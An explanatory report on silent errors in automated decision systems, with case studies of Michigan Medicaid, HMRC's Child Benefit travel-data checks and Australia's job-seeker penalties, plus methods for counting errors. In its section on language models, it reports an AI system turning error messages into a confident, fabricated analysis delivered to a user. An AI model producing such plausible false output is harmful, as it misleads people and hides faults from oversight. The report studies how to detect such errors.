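# Silent errors in automated decision systems: how wrong decisions take effect unnoticed, and how to count and reduce them

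## What a silent error is

A silent error is a wrong decision by an automated system that takes effect without anything having flagged the case for a person to check. Public agencies, health insurers and lenders use software to make decisions about individual people, and much of that software acts on its decisions without human approval. Silent errors can occur in any kind of automated decision system, including fixed eligibility rules, database matching and language models that process case files.

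In September 2025, Michigan wrongly denied Marie Noon Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. Noon, a former bank manager with a rare inflammatory arthritis, had applied in August after losing her private insurance, and she qualified under a programme for disabled adults who work. The denial stated that she was not disabled and earned too much. For some people with disabilities, Medicaid should count only half of their earnings, but according to KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled* (2026), that did not happen. Noon paid hundreds of dollars for her medicines and cut back on doctor's visits until the state approved her in January 2026.

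Who or what was at fault is disputed. Anastassia Kolosova, the attorney who helped Noon, thinks the state's rule-based eligibility system, Bridges, failed to identify Noon as disabled although the state already had the information. The consulting firm Deloitte, which has the contract to run Bridges, says it found no fault causing routine denials to disabled people, and the state says it knows of no systemic problem. Neither Deloitte nor the state answered detailed questions about Noon. The reporting mentions nothing that would have sent the file to a caseworker before the denial went out, and Noon had to contest the decision afterward.

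The *decision pipeline* is the chain of steps from incoming data to a decision that takes effect. In Noon's case, it started with her application and the state's records, went through a disability status and an income test, and ended with the denial notice. A *determination* is the decision the system reaches on one case, such as to grant, deny, suspend or send back. A *flag* is any mark, made before the determination takes effect, that sends the case to a person. A *silent error* is a wrong determination that takes effect without a flag.

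An error that took effect unnoticed is still a silent error after somebody finds it. A complaint or a spot check (a review of a random sample of unflagged cases) may reveal it, and the agency may then reverse it, but by then anyone wrongly refused has gone without money or medicine. In 2025 the UK tax authority matched travel records against child benefit claims and immediately suspended payments. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how the trouble emerged through claimants' calls and press reports. Complaints are even less likely to reveal errors in the applicant's favour, since few people appeal against an approval.

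A software crash differs from a silent error because the system stops making decisions and the stalled queue is a warning. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) catalogues an intermediate kind of fault in one language-model agent system in live use. In these "silent failures", something has broken but every status indicator stays green. A silent failure is a fault in the system, whereas a silent error is a wrong outcome in a case, and either can occur without the other. For example, software that is working correctly can wrongly deny someone if the record it uses is wrong. The catalogue could include only failures that someone had noticed by the time it closed, and an agency's complaints file likewise omits errors that nobody has noticed.

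### Four outcomes

A hypothetical agency uses a system that decides 10,000 cases a month and gets 600 of them wrong. The system flags 1,500 cases for review, including 450 of the 600 wrong ones. A decision is "wrong" here if it differs from the *reference decision*, the one that whoever counts the errors treats as correct, such as the result of a full re-examination by an experienced officer.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
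|---|---|---|---|
| **Right determination** | 1,050 (a reviewer spends time on a sound decision) | 8,350 (automation does its job) | 9,400 |
| **Wrong determination** | 450 (a reviewer has the chance to correct it) | 150 (silent errors) | 600 |
| **Total** | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |

The agency gets the bottom row without extra work, because its own software counts the flags. Reviewers' work gives it a fair idea of how many of the 1,500 flagged decisions are right and how many are wrong. It doesn't know this split for the 8,500 unflagged decisions, which include the 150 silent errors, unless it checks them.

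### Three rates from the same 150 cases

Dividing the 150 by all 10,000 cases gives 1.5%. This is the *silent error rate* in its plain sense, and a manager can use it to see what share of all the agency's decisions go wrong with nobody alerted.

Dividing by the 600 errors instead gives 25%, which is how often the flags miss a wrong determination. This rate doesn't measure the amount of harm, since a system with four errors a month, one of them silent, also scores 25%.

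Dividing by the 8,500 unflagged cases gives about 1.8%. This is the chance that a decision no person has looked at is wrong, so it is the relevant figure for a claimant who has received one. A spot check of unflagged cases estimates the same rate.

Two of these rates have other names in research on selective classification, where a machine-learned classifier gives each prediction a confidence score and declines to decide when the score is too low. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call the error rate among accepted cases (the 1.8%) the selective risk, and the rate over all cases (the 1.5%) the generalized risk. They think the selective risk is the right figure to give a patient whose prediction the system has already accepted, but not a sound basis for assessing the system overall, because it ignores the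 rejected cases. For example, if the agency flagged 8,000 cases a month and made 36 errors in the 2,000 it left unflagged, the selective risk would still be 1.8%, although silent errors would have fallen from 150 to 36.

Simple arithmetic connects the three:

- silent error rate = overall error rate × share of errors that go unflagged = 6% × 25% = 1.5%
- silent error rate = coverage × error rate among unflagged cases = 85% × 1.76% = 1.5%

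*Coverage* is the share of cases the system decides without human review. Anyone given a figure of 1.8% by a supplier also needs to know the coverage to work out how many people that figure represents.

Published figures sometimes use yet another denominator. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) reports a "silent-decision rate" of 55.1% for a simulated credit pipeline that used synthetic data and no language model. The denominator is the 3,582 cases, out of 23,000, in which at least one necessary data source had not responded and the pipeline should have handed the case to a person (an *escalation*). The same decisions make up about 8.6% of all 23,000 cases. That figure is comparable with the agency's 1.5% only if both counts use the same kind of reference decision. The benchmark treats escalation as the only correct outcome in such cases, whereas under a count based on what each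 applicant was entitled to, decisions that were right by luck would not be errors.

### Flagged does not mean corrected

Flagging a case sends it to a reviewer but doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will correct an error. The *catch rate* is the share of flagged errors that reviewers correct. At a catch rate of 80%, the agency's reviewers correct 360 of the 450 flagged errors and let 90 through. Together with the 150 silent errors, this means 240 wrong decisions take effect each month, or 2.4% of all cases.

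The 80% is an illustration, and real reviewers may do better or worse. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) assumes the same figure in a simulation of US food-benefit reviews, in which a language model checks each case file and flags discrepancies before any payment. The simulated model flags 80% of the errors visible in the file, so even if reviewers work through every flag, they correct only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the visible errors. Errors that aren't visible in the file, such as wages from a job the applicant never mentioned, get no flag, and they all stay silent if this is the only method used.

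The total of 240 also assumes that reviewers never change a sound determination to a wrong one. They see 1,050 sound determinations a month, and if they wrongly changed 2% of those, 21 more wrong decisions would take effect. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that extracts facts from financial documents, includes reviewer error in the loss that remains after human review. Its measure of a whole workflow is the sum of the loss on automatically accepted cases, this remaining loss, and the cost of reviewing multiplied by a weight λ. If each wrong decision counts as one unit of loss, the agency's total is 150 + 90 + λ × (the cost of 1,500 reviews). The weight is a policy choice that sets how much the agency will spend on reviewing to avoid one wrong decision.

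In each of the 90, a person had the case and approved it, so they are not silent errors. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) gives a hypothetical example involving Avola, a decision-support tool for benefits. According to its entry in a public algorithm register, Avola decides nothing automatically and a caseworker makes the final decision. If the citizen's data are out of date and the caseworker doesn't notice, an eligible person still loses the benefit. For that person the result is the same as Noon's, but the remedy is different. A better flag would not help, because the case has already reached a person who lacks the means, or perhaps the time, to see what is wrong with it.

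### Equal accuracy, unequal silence

The agency's system is right in 94% of cases. That figure leaves open how many of the errors anyone gets a chance to stop. Here are four systems with the same 600 errors a month and different ways of flagging, all with a catch rate of 80%:

| What the system flags | Cases reviewed | Silent errors | Wrong decisions that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 600 | 600 |
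| 1,500 cases at random | 1,500 | about 510 | about 528 |
| 1,500 cases, 450 of them wrong | 1,500 | 150 | 240 |
| Every case | 10,000 | 0 | 120 |

The two middle systems take the same amount of reviewers' time, but one lets through more than three times as many silent errors as the other. Greater accuracy doesn't necessarily mean fewer silent errors either. A system that made only 300 errors a month, 200 of them unflagged, would be right 97% of the time and still produce more silent errors than the agency's system.

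Flagging every case eliminates silent errors, but people must then review all 10,000 cases, so the decisions are no longer automated. Even then, 120 wrong decisions take effect, assuming reviewers catch errors at the same rate with nearly seven times the work. A silent error rate therefore means little unless coverage is reported with it.

In *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (April 2026), Seck calls the property that separates these systems *governability*, meaning how reliably a system flags its own errors before they take effect. For decisions such as health-insurance appeals, Seck proposes governability as a separate measure from accuracy, and perhaps a more important one. The supporting evidence is a small comparison of language-model systems in which the more accurate system also had no silent errors. Seck acknowledges that a system could achieve governability trivially by sending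 every decision to mandatory review, but it would then save no work.

Ruddell (2026) had used the word "governability" a month earlier, in *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, to mean the degree to which a model's errors are detectable before it commits to an output, and correctable once detected. Ruddell looked for warning signals inside a language model while it generates text. Seck's test is whether a wrong determination reaches a reviewer before anyone acts on it. This report uses Seck's sense because it also applies to fixed rules and data matching. Ruddell also reports that accuracy on benchmarks did not predict governability, but the evidence is thin, since the search for warning signals produced usable results for only three instruction-tuned models, two of which gave no warning.

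The problem is much older than the term. Traub and colleagues cite work by Chow from 1957 for the idea that a classifier should reject doubtful cases. Ruddell finds the closest counterpart to governability in control engineering, where fault detection means noticing a failure before it does damage. Benefit offices have had these errors without using the term for them. In 2024, KFF Health News cited a finding by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that about 100,000 eligible people in Texas had lost coverage because of errors in eligibility systems.

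## Tracing how wrong decisions get through unflagged

A silent error often begins several steps before the wrong decision. One step produces false but correctly formatted data, such as a record of a flight that the passenger cancelled, and every later step processes it as designed. To find the cause, an operator has to follow cases through the pipeline in order and ask at each step what could be wrong and why nobody would check it.

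### The steps of the pipeline

At *data intake*, the system collects what the applicant has sent and what other organisations hold about them. Software at this step usually checks that a field contains the right kind of value, so an outdated value can pass. Gaps are especially troublesome because a case in which the software failed to register a document looks the same as one in which the applicant sent nothing, and the normal procedure is to refuse it. In a complaint about Deloitte's Medicaid software, the US advocacy group Upturn (2024) alleged that people lost coverage for failing to return documents they had already sent through the online portal.

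*Record matching* is meant to join records about the same person from different sources. It can join records about different people, or join the right person's record to data that another organization collected for another purpose. A false match has the same form as a true one, and the total number of matches doesn't show how many are false.

*Encoded rules* turn law and policy into conditions that software can test. A mistake in these rules affects every case of a certain kind in the same way, so no case looks odd next to the others. Testing won't reveal the mistake if the testers compare the software with a written specification that also contains it.

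Many pipelines have no *model judgement*. When a statistical or language model does score an application, extract facts from a letter or draft a conclusion, its output has the same form whether it had good evidence or none.

*Execution* puts the determination into effect, for example by stopping a payment. It can go further than the earlier steps justified, as when software cancels a benefit even though the officer only recorded a missed appointment. If execution is immediate, anyone who later doubts the decision has no time to stop it.

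The *notice* to the person is often the first chance for someone who knows the facts to check the determination against them. If it arrives after the payment has stopped, an objection comes too late to count as a flag. The notice may also be wrong or never arrive. Maxmen (2024) reported in *Medicaid For Millions Hinges On Systems Plagued By Errors* that state eligibility systems had generated incorrect notices and sent people's paperwork to the wrong addresses.

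### Data matching: HMRC's Child Benefit checks

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must generally live in the UK, but after the first claim HMRC might not contact a family again until the child is 16, so it relied on parents to report a move abroad. To find parents who had moved without telling it, HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, the UK interior ministry. The Home Office compared these with passenger records and sent back the details of everyone who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

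The National Audit Office describes several gaps in those records. Most of the data come from details that carriers submit before departure, so a passenger who cancels on the day still appears to have left. The UK doesn't collect border control data on people leaving, and arrivals data were not available on the systems the Home Office uses to share data. The matching also covered only flights, so someone who flew to France and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. So did someone who flew out of Belfast, came back through Dublin and crossed the land border.

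HMRC knew that the data had limits and added a check. In a pilot in 2024, experienced staff looked for each matched claimant in the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), before contacting anyone. If the claimant still seemed to have a job in the UK, HMRC dropped the case and kept paying, which removed 12% of the matches. The check couldn't help self-employed people, whom PAYE doesn't cover, but it was the main safeguard against treating people who had never left the UK as emigrants.

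HMRC gave up the upfront check because of staffing. It had planned to use tax credits staff with compliance experience, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading payroll records takes judgement, because a payment might be a pension or come from an international employer, and a company director's pay is weaker evidence of where they live. HMRC thought this too complicated for inexperienced staff, so at a workshop in May 2025 it moved the check to the end of the enquiry, after the suspension. An internal audit later found that nobody had formally assessed the risk and that the scheme had no single senior owner. The news site The Detail reported in *HMRC deemed risk 'remote' before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands* that an assessment from before the suspensions had suggested the risk of such errors was "remote" and "tolerable".

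The pilot also looked for absences only in the previous 12 months, whereas the full rollout accidentally went back five years. HMRC did not notice until after the rollout had started, because the share of claimants matched was about the same as in the pilot. The longer period increased the risk of absurd results, such as an absence that had ended before the child in the claim was born.

Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment at the start of each. The letter telling families about the suspension also asked them to prove they lived in the UK. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end eligibility, and that each suspension relied on manual action by staff.

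The Home Office compared two sets of records and applied a 12-week threshold, which is not machine learning. *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, nevertheless treats the scheme as an AI system because it automatically tracks and flags people. Anyone who took that label literally might look for a faulty model, when the problems were in the data and in the decision to move a check.

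It is debatable whether the wrongful suspensions were silent errors, because staff handled every case. If the person who suspended a payment was reviewing the determination, these were flagged errors that a reviewer missed, but if that person was only carrying it out, they were silent. The answer depends on what staff could check at that point, which was not much. The remaining upfront checks covered whether the claimant had died, had stopped receiving the benefit, was a government employee posted abroad or was already under enquiry. None of these would show that an ordinary family had come home by ferry, so the suspensions were much closer to silent errors than to failures of review.

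The National Audit Office compared the outcomes of the two stages as they stood in April 2026:

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Matches investigated** | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| **Confirmed ineligible** | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| **Confirmed eligible by an enquiry** | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| **Removed by the payroll check** | 527 (13%), before any suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
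| **Not yet settled** | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The pilot's 13% and the 12% above refer to the same 527 cases. The 12% is lower because its denominator also includes matches that HMRC had removed for other reasons.

Published counts of the eligible families whose payments HMRC suspended vary widely. The National Audit Office's press summary gives "over 8000", which corresponds to the 8,829 in the table. This leaves out another 5,327 families whose payments HMRC also suspended before clearing them through the later payroll check. The best available figure is the total of 14,156 families, or 59% of the enquiries.

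The higher figure, over 17,000, is a count of payments that HMRC had restarted, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. HMRC later corrected its data after more quality assurance. *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, reports that 9,600 of about 23,800 cases in the corrected data involved incorrect receipt of the benefit. That leaves at most 14,200 eligible families, so 17,000 is too high as a count of them. Early figures were too low. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* quotes a letter in which HMRC said 3,673 customers had been confirmed as eligible.

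Even the figure of 14,156 is uncertain. Late in October, HMRC began letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which the National Audit Office thinks probably lowered the standard of evidence. Some of the 8,829 may therefore have been ineligible. The 9,010 may include eligible families who never answered the letter, because HMRC's procedure was to end payments to people who didn't reply. Nobody has re-examined the cases thoroughly enough to say how large either group is.

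Moving the payroll check doesn't explain all the harm. In the pilot, with the check in place, 1,411 of the 3,656 families whose payments HMRC suspended were eligible, or 39%. HMRC took the other 61% as support for suspending payments immediately, since its other Child Benefit enquiries found fraud or error in only about half of cases. Had the check still come first in 2025, it would have spared roughly 5,300 families and left nearly 9,000 eligible ones with their payments suspended. (The estimate is rough because the simplified check that HMRC used later was more generous to claimants.)

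The pilot also included few cases from Northern Ireland, where the data were weakest. There were probably only about 140, and an HMRC official quoted by Civil Service World thought that might have been too few to reveal the problem with journeys through Dublin.

HMRC was slow to see the trouble because its indicators covered compliant and non-compliant claims and the losses it had prevented, but did not directly measure how claimants were faring. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise, but telephone calls did. HMRC handled 403 calls from people under enquiry in the week from 22 September, equal to 8% of active enquiries, and 1,131, or 13%, a week later. It had expected more calls as the scheme grew, and recognised only around mid-October that it needed to act. It then opened 5,240 enquiries in the week from 20 October, more than in any other week, before stopping at the end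 of the month.

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with an upfront payroll check and at least a month for families to reply before any suspension. A family's reply can now flag a wrong suspension and stop it before it takes effect.

### An outdated rule: Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

A rule can produce wrong decisions even when every fact in the file is right. Australia pays income support to job seekers on condition that they apply for work, attend appointments and complete other tasks. Since 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework, which runs on a largely automated computer system, has set penalties for people who repeatedly fail to do so. At the third failure in its final "penalty zone", an officer at Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefit, considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer found none and recorded the failure, the system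 automatically cancelled the payment. The person then had to wait four weeks and reapply.

Until April 2022 this followed the law, which said the government "must" impose the penalty in such cases. Parliament then changed "must" to "may". Officers now had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate even when someone had no excuse, for instance if they had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. The software had no step for this judgement, and officers didn't make it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the government unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments before it paused these cancellations in July 2024.

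The system automatically cancelled payments to another 45 people after the pause. The pause applied to one section of the social security law, but the system kept cancelling payments under another, which covered people who hadn't met a "reconnection requirement" within four weeks. The government paused those cancellations in late September.

The number of silent errors among the 964 depends on the reference decision. All the cancellations were unlawful because nobody had exercised the discretion, but an officer who did exercise it might still have made some of them. Counting only wrong outcomes could therefore give a lower total than counting unlawful decisions. The employment department, which sets the policy, was reviewing each case in 2025.

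The mistake began with the drafting of the new law. The department's policy staff thought its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood the new wording, which the lawyers had never designed to support automation. A year before the law took effect, Services Australia asked what removing "must" would mean and said it was "critically important" to meet. The department replied that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them. That reassurance settled the matter, and the Ombudsman found no further concerns from Services Australia in the record.

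Both agencies had quality assurance, but none of it checked the working system against the new law. The department tested the software against its own business rules before each release, and it had not changed its processes because it believed the law didn't require it to. Its other reviews dealt mostly with individual decisions, training and guidance. Services Australia had a tool for checking whether legislation supported its decisions, and a team that investigated serious harm to customers. The Ombudsman thought both were unlikely to find the error because the agency assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. A reviewer who shared that assumption could have examined all 964 cases without finding the error.

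The Ombudsman recommends testing systems from the legislation up, after each modification and throughout the system's life. Ongoing testing matters here because the law had changed and the software hadn't, so a policy of testing only after software changes would never have prompted a test.

The cancellations were also hard to notice in the monthly totals. There were 964 over 27 months, or about 36 a month for the whole country. In the hypothetical agency with 10,000 decisions a month, 36 more refusals would raise the refusal rate by about a third of a percentage point. Australia may not have had even that small an increase, because the practice was the same before and after April 2022.

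External lawyers raised the problem in September 2023, 17 months after the law changed, while they were advising the department on another issue. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice on it. It received draft advice in March 2024, paused the cancellations on 4 July and got the final version in September. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have paused the cancellations at the first warning, but thought the draft gave it enough reason to act without delay. By waiting, the department left job seekers exposed to cancellations that may have been unlawful.

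This system also had ordinary software faults. Two of them kept people in the penalty zone too long, affecting 1,165 job seekers. The department's repairs then caused a new fault that wrongly applied 99 penalties. Deloitte finished a review of the system in June 2025 and concluded that it could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions.

### Wrong categories: Medicaid eligibility software

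Software that decides on Medicaid has to put each applicant in the right category before it can apply the right rule. If Marie Noon's attorney is right about the cause of her denial, a wrong status led Michigan's system to use the wrong income formula. The system could then have refused her even though its calculations were correct, and checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the error. Noon says that when she phoned the state for help, the workers knew nothing about the programme she had applied to.

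The July 2026 KFF Health News investigation also describes a less visible error, in which people are approved for the wrong programme. In 2023, Texas enrolled Lilly Livingston, who has Down syndrome and was recovering from major surgery, in a limited programme for cancer screening and family planning. The state confirms the mistake but says her full Medicaid coverage never lapsed, which her attorney disputes. In 2024, a lobbyist for mental health providers told Michigan that people with disabilities were being automatically enrolled in Plan First, a similar programme there. Such cases are recorded as approvals, so a manager who examines only denials will miss them.

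Michigan denied any problem with Plan First until the reporters produced the lobbyist's email. It then acknowledged a change, in place since January 2025, that prevents the software from approving Plan First until it has evaluated every other kind of coverage. The state said the change was not meant to correct system errors, but the new order would stop the software from ending its search too early at a limited programme.

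The state's totals showed a possible warning when enrolment in the Medicaid category that includes people with disabilities fell by 10% in roughly four years. The former head of Michigan's community mental health association found this unusual, because people generally leave the category only when they die or recover from a temporary disability. The state gives other reasons for the drop, including renewals after the pandemic and moves to other kinds of coverage. A drop like this can justify reviewing some case files, but it can't show how many people lost coverage wrongly.

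The strongest official finding comes from Tennessee. Medicaid beneficiaries there sued the state in 2020, saying that its Deloitte-built system "does not reliably test for eligibility" in several disability categories. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Tennessee had violated federal law and the US Constitution. Deloitte was not a defendant. In Michigan, the cause is still disputed, and the evidence is mainly individual cases, emails and the experience of advocates. Noon's attorney says her organisation gets "maybe two or three" calls a month about denials in Noon's programme. We can't calculate an error rate from those calls, because many people who are wrongly denied will never call a disability lawyer.

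### Errors that become plausible text

Fixed rules and data matching generally pass bad data along in a recognisable form, but a language model can turn it into a convincing explanation. *When Errors Become Narratives*, by the independent researcher Wei Wu, calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". Wu studied 22 incidents that occurred over about eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that Wu designed and operates. The system runs about 40 scheduled jobs, some of which use language models to summarise notes and send the results to the user.

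In one incident, a malformed character in text from the web cut short a request to a model, and the server returned an error message. Because of a logging mistake, the system stored that message where a later step expected findings from the user's notes. Another model call, told to look for connections between the findings, received a collection of error codes and produced an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that did not exist. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.) The user received the analysis as a routine digest. The most important fix was to send diagnostic messages to a separate output channel.

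Wu's system made no decisions about benefits, but a benefits agency could have the same kind of fault. Suppose a document service breaks down and returns an error page instead of a doctor's letter. A fixed rule that needs a date would probably reject the page. A language model instructed to summarise the medical evidence might write that the file contains no current evidence of disability, and the next step could refuse the claim on that basis.

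Wu sorts the incidents by how the fault escaped notice:

| Kind of silent failure | Incidents | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Environment quirks | 1 | Sound code fails because the live machine behaves differently from the test machine |
| Mistaken design assumptions | 4 | Code expects a file location or input format that doesn't occur in real use |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | Part of the system discards an error, or passes it on without its cause |
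| Fabrication | 4 | The system turns bad input into confident false content |
| Skipped operations and blind diagnostics | 8 | Someone forgets a set-up step, or a diagnostic tool fails and its empty result looks normal |

Wu considers only fabrication to be specific to systems with language models, and one of the four fabrication incidents did not require a model to make anything up. A model call had failed, and an ordinary backup script produced leftover headings that looked enough like a weekly review to pass casual inspection for weeks. The blind diagnostics closely resemble the problem with HMRC's travel data. In Wu's system, the operating system denied some tools permission to look, and their empty results were recorded as normal. HMRC's matches included people whose return journey was not covered by the data.

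Wu divides nearly every incident into a trigger that starts the fault, an amplifier that spreads it and a concealer that hides it. Wu argues that repairing only the trigger achieves little because another will always occur. HMRC's case can be divided the same way. A journey home through Dublin was one trigger among many, immediate suspension without a payroll check was the amplifier, and the concealer was a set of indicators that left out the effect on eligible families. Removing Northern Irish travellers from the matches would not have helped the family that cancelled its flight.

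People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading what the system had sent to the user. The system's 4,286 automated tests found almost none, partly because a failure caught by a test would not have counted as silent. Wu also found that the existing checks could not have fully caught any of the first 15 incidents in advance, but that the checks added afterward would substantially block a repeat of 13. For months, 67 checks had run an empty command and passed every time. Wu's team discovered this only when they deliberately introduced a fault and the alarm did not go off.

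These figures describe one system with an attentive owner. Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, classified the incidents without an independent check. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to a benefits office, though the categories are a useful list of places to look for silent errors.

### Questions for tracing a pipeline

An operator can work through these questions with a few real cases in hand, preferably including one that turned out to be wrong:

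- **Data intake.** What event creates each record, and what events leave no record? Can the system tell "nothing exists" from "the lookup failed"?
- **Record matching.** Which later check compares a match with an independent source, and who has the authority to remove that check? Did the pilot include enough cases from the groups for whom the data are weakest?
- **Encoded rules.** When did someone last compare the software with the current law, rather than with its specification? Where the law says "may", at what point does a person make that judgement?
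- **Categories.** Which single field, if wrong, would change every calculation after it? Can approval for a limited programme end the search for a better one?
- **Model judgement.** What does the model receive when an earlier step fails? What does it write if someone deliberately gives it an error page in place of a document?
- **Execution.** Does the determination take effect before the person can reply? If managers pause one kind of decision, can the system reach the same result by another route?
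- **Notice.** How would the agency learn that a letter had gone to the wrong address? Does it count calls and objections separately for each scheme, or only in a total where a new problem would disappear?
- **Stopping.** Who can halt the system when a serious doubt arises, and what happens to the people affected while that person waits for certainty?
- **The checks themselves.** When did someone last introduce a fault on purpose to see whether the alarm would go off?

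## Counting silent errors in a running system

Tracing a few cases through a pipeline can show where errors go unnoticed, but not how many there are. The hypothetical agency makes 8,500 unflagged decisions a month and does not know which are wrong. To estimate how many are, it has to decide a random sample of those cases again and compare the results with the system's decisions. Most of the effort goes into making the new decisions more trustworthy than the original ones.

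### Fixing the reference decisions

A mistaken reference decision can make a correct system decision look like an error. Suppose the agency re-decides 500 unflagged cases, 9 of which the system decided wrongly. If reviewers mistakenly disagree with 1% of the other 491, they will report about five extra errors, and the estimate will be more than 50% too high.

Two people should decide each case separately, without seeing the system's determination, its confidence score or any reasons it drafted, because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. If a language model has summarised the file, the reviewers should read the original documents instead, since the summary may contain the error. If they disagree, an adjudicator, usually someone more senior, settles the case, also without seeing the system's answer. Nobody compares the result with the system's determination until the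 case is settled.

The agency should also measure how well its reviewers agree, and the plain percentage is misleading when errors are rare. Suppose each reviewer disagrees with the system in 10 of the 500 cases, but only 3 of those are the same cases. The reviewers agree on 97.2% of the sample, which sounds excellent until one works out that two people picking 10 cases at random would agree on about 96.1%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, removes the part due to chance:

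κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.972 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With a result of 0.29, the agency should find out why its reviewers judged the same files so differently before it counts errors.

Reviewers also need to know what evidence they may use. A reviewer who uses only the case file will repeat any error caused by a false record in it, such as HMRC's record of a flight that the parent had cancelled. Finding such an error requires new evidence, for instance from a call to the claimant. Gathering that evidence costs far more than reviewing the file, so an agency might review every sampled case on paper and gather new evidence for only a random subset.

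The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) used a partial version of this procedure to examine Medicare Advantage, the private health plans within Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65. For its report *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), coding experts and physicians re-examined cases in which an insurer had refused prior authorization, meaning approval of a treatment before the patient gets it. If a physician thought the refused treatment was medically necessary, a panel of three discussed the case and reached a consensus. If the physician agreed with the refusal, the panel normally didn't review it. The count may well be too low, because the panel could catch refusals wrongly judged to be errors but not errors the physician had missed. The reviewers also knew that the insurer had refused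 every request in the sample, and the coding experts read the insurer's reasons.

Some cases have more than one acceptable answer. One insurer refused a CT scan because the patient had not had an X-ray first. HHS OIG's physicians thought the scan necessary, and Medicare's rule doesn't require other tests beforehand. But officials at the agency that runs Medicare said insurers could add their own evidence-based criteria if these didn't contradict Medicare's rules. HHS OIG found the guidance too vague to tell whether such refusals were allowed, so it counted refusals of requests that "met Medicare coverage rules" and did not call them all improper.

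An agency can record "arguable" as a third result, next to "right" and "wrong", and report the error rate with and without the arguable cases. If reviewers find 9 clear errors and 4 arguable ones in 500 cases, the rate is 2.6% with the arguable cases and 1.8% without them. A supplier that reports only the lower figure should say what it did with the arguable cases.

Language-model systems have the same difficulty. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, examined a pipeline in which one model answers heart-disease questions and another checks each claim in the answer against European guidelines. They audited all 606 claims that the checking model had rejected on its first pass:

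| What the audit found | Claims |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guidelines | 284 |
| The claim was consistent with the guidelines and the checker was wrong | 235 |
| The claim was correct according to another source, and the guidelines didn't directly contradict it | 50 |
| The claim followed a different version of the guidelines | 37 |

Treating the checker's verdicts as reference decisions would have produced an error count about twice the true number. The last row also shows why a reference decision needs a date, because a decision can be right under an old law and wrong under the new one, as in Australia.

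A stronger language model may not be a reliable substitute for human reviewers. When Masimov and colleagues had one re-judge the same claims using the same guideline passages, it repeated the checker's mistake in 113 of the 235 cases where the checker was wrong. Newer models may do better, but an agency can only find that out by comparing their decisions with human reference decisions.

### Why appeals give the wrong answer

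The agency already has some re-decided cases in its appeals file. These are a poor basis for an estimate because people choose whether to appeal, and those who do may differ in many ways from those who don't.

Medicare Advantage has unusually good public data on refusals and appeals, although the figures cover decisions by insurers' staff as well as by software. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, reports that insurers decided 52.8 million requests for prior authorization in 2024 and refused 4.1 million in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

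The reversals come to about 380,000, or 9% of all refusals. If each reversal is counted as an error, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if every refusal that nobody appealed was right, to 98%, if all of those were wrong. The appeals data can't narrow this range, and even the 9% may be too high, because an insurer may reverse a decision after the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time.

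The newest figures come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). In 2025, six large Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the non-urgent refusals that people appealed, with rates ranging from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90% at Centene. Because the 2025 figure covers only those six insurers and leaves out urgent requests, it doesn't show that the rate has fallen since 2024. Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so one that reports reversing 0% may have received none.

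Reversal rates vary widely with the kind of care. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. People appealed 18% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 95% of the refusals appealed. For long-term care hospitals, the reversal rate was 36%, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests*. For inpatient rehabilitation, the American Hospital Association cites rates from 14% to 86%.

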